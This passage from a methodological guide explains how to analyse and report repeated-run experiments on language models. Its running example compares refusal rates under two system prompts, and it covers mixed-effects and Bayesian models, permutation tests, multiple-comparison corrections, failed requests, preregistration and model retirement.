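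Normal intervals are often unreliable because most scenarios produce nearly the same outcome in every run. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* found that, with three runs per configuration and success rates modeled on real agent results, the normal interval covered a configuration's true success rate only 25% of the time, while Wilson intervals covered it nearly 95% of the time.

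The false certainty also affects a claim about these six scenarios only. The estimated run-to-run variance is zero for prompt B, so the standard error of the difference comes entirely from prompt A and is just 6.2 points. Weighting scenarios by their estimated precision makes the problem worse, because cells with a standard error of zero would get all the weight. The scenario-level test mostly avoids the problem because it measures the spread between scenarios directly. It fails only if the differences are identical across scenarios, for example if no run under either prompt produces a refusal.

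### Mixed-effects logistic regression

A mixed-effects model describes all the sources of variation at once. The inputs are the individual outcomes, labeled by condition, scenario and session. If x is 0 for prompt A and 1 for prompt B, the log odds of refusal in scenario i and session j are

α + βx + aᵢ + bᵢx + cⱼ + dⱼx.

Here β is the typical effect of the prompt. The terms aᵢ and cⱼ let the baseline vary between scenarios and sessions, and bᵢ and dⱼ let the effect vary. Software estimates β and the variances of these four terms, usually assuming that each term has a normal distribution.

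Many studies leave out bᵢ. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) ran each medical case 20 times and gave each case its own baseline, which handles the correlation between repeated runs. But like Järviniemi and colleagues' pooled model, it assumed that a condition had the same effect in every case. Leaving out bᵢ can greatly change the p-value. For the six scenarios above, an exact test that allows different baselines but not different effects gives p = 0.0008, compared with 0.15 from the scenario-level test.

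Logistic models can also fail to produce an estimate, especially when many cells are all zeros or all ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports that a logistic mixed model could not be estimated from its data. The paper instead used a linear model of the probability with the Kenward–Roger test, which adjusts for small samples. With only a few sessions, software often estimates the variance between them as exactly zero, and the model then makes no adjustment for sessions.

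The effect β is in log odds, which can be hard to interpret. An increase of 1 raises a refusal rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 95% only to 98%. To report an effect in percentage points, the team has to average the model's predicted rates over scenarios.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model adds prior distributions for the unknown quantities, which keeps the estimates finite when a cell is all zeros or ones. In the beta-binomial model, each scenario has its own refusal rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, and the number of refusals has a binomial distribution with that rate. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) argues that this kind of model is useful for many questions when each prompt has few trials.

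Bowyer and colleagues' version has two unknowns, the overall rate θ and a number d that sets how alike the scenarios are. It draws 10,000 pairs of values from the priors, weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed counts, and resamples the pairs according to those weights. The interval is the middle 95% of the resampled θ values.

With few scenarios, the prior on d strongly affects the width of that interval. Under this model, the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d), and its median under the prior is 0.59. Judging by the correlations reported earlier, this prior suits refusals, but it would be a poor choice for a behavior that varies mostly from run to run. Comparing two prompts on the same scenarios requires a larger model that links each scenario's two rates, because two separate models would lose the benefit of pairing.

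### Permutation tests

As in the shuffling tests described earlier, the team running a permutation test keeps every outcome in place, reassigns the labels A and B many times, and counts how often the absolute difference is at least as large as the observed one. Each reassignment must follow the same rule that originally assigned the labels.

Suppose the worked example used the schedule described earlier, in which a coin toss set the order of each pair of runs. The two runs disagreed in 12 pairs, and prompt B produced the refusal in 11 of them. Random swaps within pairs would give a split at least this uneven with probability 26/4,096, or about 0.006.

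If the team had instead shuffled the labels freely among the ten runs of each scenario, the correct test would also shuffle them that way and would give p = 0.0008. Shuffling all 60 labels together would be wrong in either case, because the schedule guaranteed five runs of each prompt in every scenario.

If the team had run each prompt in separate sessions, it would have to swap whole sessions. The number of sessions would then limit the p-value, as the number of networks does for Vaid. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

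The test doesn't assume normality, and drift on the server can't invalidate it. It does assume that one run's condition doesn't affect another run's outcome, and it tests only whether the prompt changed any outcomes in this experiment. To make a claim about new scenarios, the team can instead flip the signs of whole scenario differences, which gives p = 0.25 here. That version assumes that if the prompt has no average effect, positive and negative differences of the same size are equally likely.

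### Simple averages or full models

Miller's formulas rely on averages and large samples. The slides for the talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* call them "not wrong statistically, but very myopic", and argue that generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, handle nearly every variation of the problem. NIST's *New Report* accepts simple averages as valid for claims about new questions, but finds that well-specified mixed models, which require more assumptions about the data, give narrower intervals and also estimate how hard each question is.

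NIST's evidence comes from 22 models answering the same questions, which gives a mixed-effects model a lot of shared information. A team comparing two prompts on one model has much less, so it would probably gain less precision from a mixed-effects model. For a balanced experiment, the scenario-level test is easier to check and usually leads to the same conclusion. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for instance, checked a paired analysis of averages with a mixed-effects logistic model, which confirmed the result.

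The choice of method is more likely to matter when scenarios have very different numbers of runs, when both scenarios and sessions vary, or when rates are close to 0% or 100%. In those cases, a full model is worth fitting if it lets the effect vary between scenarios.

Whether scenarios are treated as fixed or random often matters more. The choice depends on the estimand, though researchers may prefer to treat scenarios as fixed when they can't say what wider population the scenarios represent. The two approaches agree if the prompt has the same effect in every scenario and diverge as the effect varies. In the worked example, the evidence that B changed behavior in the six scenarios tested is strong (p = 0.006), but the evidence that it would do so in new scenarios is weak (p = 0.15). NIST likewise found pairs of models that may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on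 the wider population of similar questions.

### Many conditions and metrics

If a team runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and none of the effects is real, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The number of possible tests grows quickly as models and prompts are added. In Arawjo's example, eight models with five prompts each make 40 combinations and 780 possible pairwise comparisons.

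Suppose a team tests four metrics and gets p-values of 0.008, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0125, so only the first result passes. Holm's method also keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.02 is above 0.0167, so again only the first result passes.

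The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest p-value that is no more than its rank times 0.05/4, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. The third-smallest p-value, 0.03, is below 0.0375, so the first three results are significant. This method suits exploratory work with many metrics, but researchers who will announce any single significant result need Bonferroni or Holm.

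These corrections can be too strict when tests share scenarios, because the test results are correlated. A permutation test can allow for this correlation. After each reshuffle, the team calculates a test statistic for every metric and records the largest. A metric's original result is significant at the 5% level if its statistic exceeds the recorded maximum in at least 95% of the reshuffles. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf, a stepwise method of this general kind, but only with at least 30 items. For intervals that must all be correct at once, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni.

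As with repeated looks, none of these corrections can repair a standard error that ignores shared scenarios.

### Overlapping error bars

Readers often compare two conditions by checking whether their error bars overlap. Charts frequently show bars of one standard error on either side of the estimate. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that such bars cover the true value only about 68% of the time, so a gap between them can be noise.

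With 95% intervals, the overlap check errs in the other direction by missing some significant differences. If two equally wide intervals from independent samples just touch, the estimates are 2 × 1.96 standard errors apart. The standard error of their difference is √2 times that of each estimate, so the difference is 2.77 of its own standard errors from zero and p is about 0.006. The estimates can therefore still differ significantly at the 5% level when the intervals overlap slightly.

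Overlap is even less informative for paired data. In the running example with 40 scenarios and 25 runs of each, suppose the refusal rate is 30% under prompt A and 38% under prompt B. The intervals for new scenarios run from about 19% to 41% and from 27% to 49%, and overlap over most of their length. But those widths mainly reflect differences between scenarios, which cancel in the comparison. The difference of 8 points has a standard error of 2.6, so it is more than three standard errors from zero. A chart comparing the prompts should show the difference with its own interval.

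## What to record and report

Readers can judge an interval or a test only if they know how the researchers produced the runs behind it. Many published papers omit much of this information, and researchers who didn't save it at the time often can't recover it later.

### Current practice

Pape and colleagues measured how much the inference engine can shift scores and also surveyed how often researchers name it. They collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used a language model to identify the 9,018 in which researchers had run open models locally. Of these, 2,257 gave no link to code, and only 820 of those (36%) named the engine.

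The other papers linked to code or a project page, which can reveal the engine but often doesn't. Of 6,098 GitHub repositories, 460 were deleted or contained no code, and another 1,778 had no file listing the software the code needs.

Statistical tests are also scarce. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks from the academic literature, found that researchers rarely used them. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* puts the share that used them at 16%. According to the same article, companies seldom label their error bars clearly. Anthropic, for example, described one set only as "bootstrap sampling within problems". If that means resampling the runs of each problem, the bars support claims only about the problems tested.

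Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to rerun studies drawn from 85 articles at two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of these articles, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. The team got only five of the 18 to work. They ran each one up to 30 times, within a budget of $500, and counted a published number as reproduced if it fell within the middle 95% of their own results. They partly reproduced two of the five studies and failed to reproduce the other three.

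One paper whose results failed to reproduce had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other programming languages. Fifteen reruns gave a range of 46% to 55%. The paper didn't specify a model snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one, and the gap could come from the model, the code or the original measurement. In the most successful reproduction, 25 of 32 published values fell within the range of the reruns, and most of the others were close to it.

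The study provides stronger evidence that outsiders can't rerun most of this work than that the findings were wrong. Only 29 of the 85 articles reported the temperature, and eight identified the model only by a general term such as "ChatGPT". At least four of the 18 promising studies depended on models that OpenAI had since retired.

### What to record for each run

The table lists what the team in the running example should save, and the doubt that each entry can settle.

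| Record | Doubt it settles |
|---|---|
| Requested snapshot, endpoint and host, plus the model name in each response | Did every request reach the same model? |
| Engine, version, numerical precision and hardware, where known | Could different software explain the result? |
| All settings, including defaults, reasoning effort, token limit and seed | Did both conditions use the same settings? |
| Start and end time of each request | Did the service change during the study, and did the change affect both conditions equally? |
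| Planned and actual run order, with scenario, session and block | Were the conditions really interleaved? |
| Cache settings and cached-token counts | Are some outcomes copies, or was the cache warm for only one condition? |
| Failed and retried requests, with error messages | Did one condition lose more runs, or runs of a particular kind? |
| Exact prompts, raw outputs and the reason each output stopped | Would another scoring rule give a different result? |
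| Judge model, version, prompt, settings and verdicts | Did the scoring change between conditions? |

How much a team can record depends on who runs the model. Teams using a provider's API usually don't know the engine or precision, so Pape and colleagues recommend recording the date and any version code in the response. For a gateway, they also recommend recording which host answered each request and whether the gateway could retry or switch hosts.

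In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models whether to invest in a startup, first in September 2025 and again a year later. The 2025 software didn't save the model name in each response, so Facchini had to check the providers' billing records instead. This worked for three of the four models, but OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough. The software had saved every prompt, and the files from the two years were identical byte for byte, so a change in wording can't explain the different results.

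Raw outputs are worth recording because scoring is easy to get wrong. Verma scored one set of 1,319 math answers with three rules for finding the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. The reason each output stopped is also worth recording. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59% of answers were cut off and accuracy was 51.6%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, 0.2% were cut off and accuracy was 93.2%.

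Verma advises creating the record before the first run, because someone who reconstructs it later can miss the setting that changed the result. Even a complete record may not make every token reproducible, because customers of a commercial service can't see the server's batch and cache history.

### Failed requests

Dropping failed requests is harmless if failures are unrelated to the outcome and equally common in every scenario. Otherwise it can create a false difference between conditions.

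Suppose the refusal rate is 30% in every scenario under both prompts, but prompt B makes compliant answers longer, so 20% of them exceed the time limit. In 1,000 runs under B, the team gets 300 refusals, 560 compliant answers and 140 errors. If the team drops the errors, B's refusal rate becomes 300/860, or 34.9%. Prompt A has no errors and stays at 30%. The false difference of 4.9 points is more than twice the naive standard error.

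In general, if refusals fail with probability f and compliant answers with probability g, the expected rate among completed runs is about

p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − g)],

which equals the true rate p only if f = g (or if p is 0 or 1).

Retrying until every run succeeds doesn't fix this bias. Each retry is a new draw in which a long answer can fail again, so the 1,000 completed runs would still contain 34.9% refusals on average. Dropping errors can also make the refusal rate too low. If a provider's filter blocks a harmful request and the team's software logs the block as an error, dropping that run removes what the team may want to count as a refusal.

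The team should decide in advance which errors count as outcomes, and report the remaining failures separately for each condition. It can then calculate how much the failures could change the result. If all 140 missing answers were refusals, B's refusal rate would be 44%, and if none were, it would be 30%. The observed difference between the prompts is therefore between 0 and 14 points. With ten failures, the range would be one point wide.

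In Facchini's data, 251 of 248,400 responses broke the required one-line format. Claude's malformed responses were concentrated in certain hours and certain types of founder, so excluding them would have biased its estimated effects. There were so few that the estimates would have changed by at most 0.007 standard deviations. Facchini recovered all 251 responses with a fixed rule.

### What to report with a result

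For the running example, with a third arm that repeats prompt A as a null comparison, a good report could be as short as this (the results are invented):

> In November 2026, system prompt B raised this snapshot's refusal rate by 8 points, from 30% to 38% (95% interval 2.8 to 13.2, from a t-test on 40 scenario differences). The estimate applies to new scenarios written to the same rules. The team ran each of 40 scenarios 25 times per arm, in five sessions with the arms interleaved. The variance of the effect between scenarios was 0.020, and the variance between runs of one scenario was 0.084. The effect ranged from 5 to 12 points across sessions, about what run-to-run noise would produce. Two arms that both used prompt A differed by 0.9 points (−1.7 to 3.5). Six of 3,000 requests failed, two in each of the three arms. The returned model name stayed the same, and repeated checks of token probabilities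 detected no change in the endpoint.

The unit of analysis here is the scenario, and the two variances let another team plan the size of its own study.

Pape and colleagues also recommend publishing the score for each item so that readers can run paired tests. A file with one row per run, labeled by scenario, condition, session and time, would be better because readers could also calculate intervals for other estimands.

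### What the guidelines ask for

The main guidelines agree on recording the model version, the settings and some form of log. They differ much more on dependence between runs.

Lin's checklist for psychologists is the best guide to what to record and report. Lin asks researchers to define the unit of analysis in advance and to report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation. When there are few clusters, Lin recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses instead of ordinary clustered standard errors.

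The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, which 22 researchers wrote and last revised in June 2026, separate requirements from recommendations. They call for inferential statistics where applicable, but none of the eight guidelines is specifically about dependence. One recommends including an open model as a baseline, which later researchers can rerun after a commercial model becomes unavailable.

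Official guidance has concentrated on measuring what models can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released as a draft for comment in January 2026, covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. It recommends several trials per item and warns that batching can vary the output even at temperature zero. It also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores to catch a host that serves a degraded model.

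However, the document doesn't explain that trials of the same item are correlated, or how to allow for this. It also excludes the interpretation of results, refusal testing, and studies of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which rules out most experiments that compare behavior rates.

Government institutes have published the missing statistical advice separately. NIST has published work on mixed models, and *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses hierarchical Bayesian models for nested data. An evaluator therefore has to combine procedural advice from one document with statistical advice from another. Neither Lin's checklist nor the network's document includes run order or cache state among the items to report, though Verma's does.

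There is little evidence yet that following such guidelines makes studies easier to reproduce. Angermeir and colleagues found no link between reproducibility and features such as a fixed model version, but with only five studies they were unlikely to find one. Official quality badges didn't help much either, since about half of the articles with a badge for reusable materials no longer met its requirements a year later.

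### Preregistration

Preregistration means fixing the research plan before collecting the data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it best practice and counts drafting the results report before testing begins as part of it. For a repeated-run experiment, the plan should specify the estimand, the unit of analysis, the schedule, the stopping rule and the treatment of failed requests. It should also cover what the team will do if the endpoint changes or disappears halfway through.

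Preregistration is especially useful here because experiments can be cheap to repeat. Once the scenarios exist, repeating the experiment in the running example costs only $40, so a researcher could rerun it until prompt B appears to work, then publish only the last attempt. A public plan doesn't rule this out, since the researcher could run the experiment first and register afterwards. Request times show whether the published runs came after the plan, but not whether the researcher left out earlier attempts. The plan should therefore disclose all pilot runs and state how many times the team will repeat the full experiment.

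Facchini fixed a plan for one of three studies before the first model call. The plan was a dated local file, which offers weaker protection than a public registration because outsiders can't verify the date. Facchini later changed the outcome measure and the level of analysis, but disclosed the changes and reported both versions. The predicted effect was significant in 34 of 36 cases under the planned analysis and 33 of 36 under the revised one, so the changes made little difference.

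### How long a finding lasts

Facchini argues that a finding about a hosted model expires when the provider changes or retires the model, even if the finding was correct. Within 13 months, providers had retired two of the study's four original models, and a third was no longer available through the service the study used. OpenAI had scheduled the fourth, a dated GPT-4.1 snapshot, for shutdown in January 2027. The providers' stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model whose stated period was six, although OpenAI's policy allows exceptions.

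The evidence that the GPT-4.1 snapshot changed before its retirement is less clear. In 2025 it offered 0.47 standard deviations more money to founders from elite universities, and a year later the gap was 0.37. In a joint test, nine such effects changed significantly (p = 0.005), but when Facchini grouped the calls by founder name, no single effect changed significantly after correction.

That test accounts for differences between names but not between sessions, and each date had only one session. A repeat five weeks later gave almost the same university effect, 0.38, which suggests that the change over the year was real. But two of the other eight effects moved about as much in those five weeks as they had in the year, and Claude Fable 5.1's university effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same five weeks. Either some services change within weeks or sessions vary more than the error bars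 indicate, and one session per date isn't enough to tell which.

The direction of the effect was much more stable than its size. Founders from elite universities did better in all 16 sets of runs, across models from five providers. But the effect can change form between a model and its successor. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave only about €9,000 more. Someone who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly disappeared.

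A finding remains true of the model that the researchers tested, even after the provider changes it. But a present-tense claim such as "this model refuses more under prompt B" implies that the result also describes whatever model now has that name. Researchers should therefore include the snapshot and the test dates in the claim itself. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes, not at fixed intervals. Since a provider can change a model without announcing it, following that advice requires someone to keep monitoring the endpoint after the study ends.
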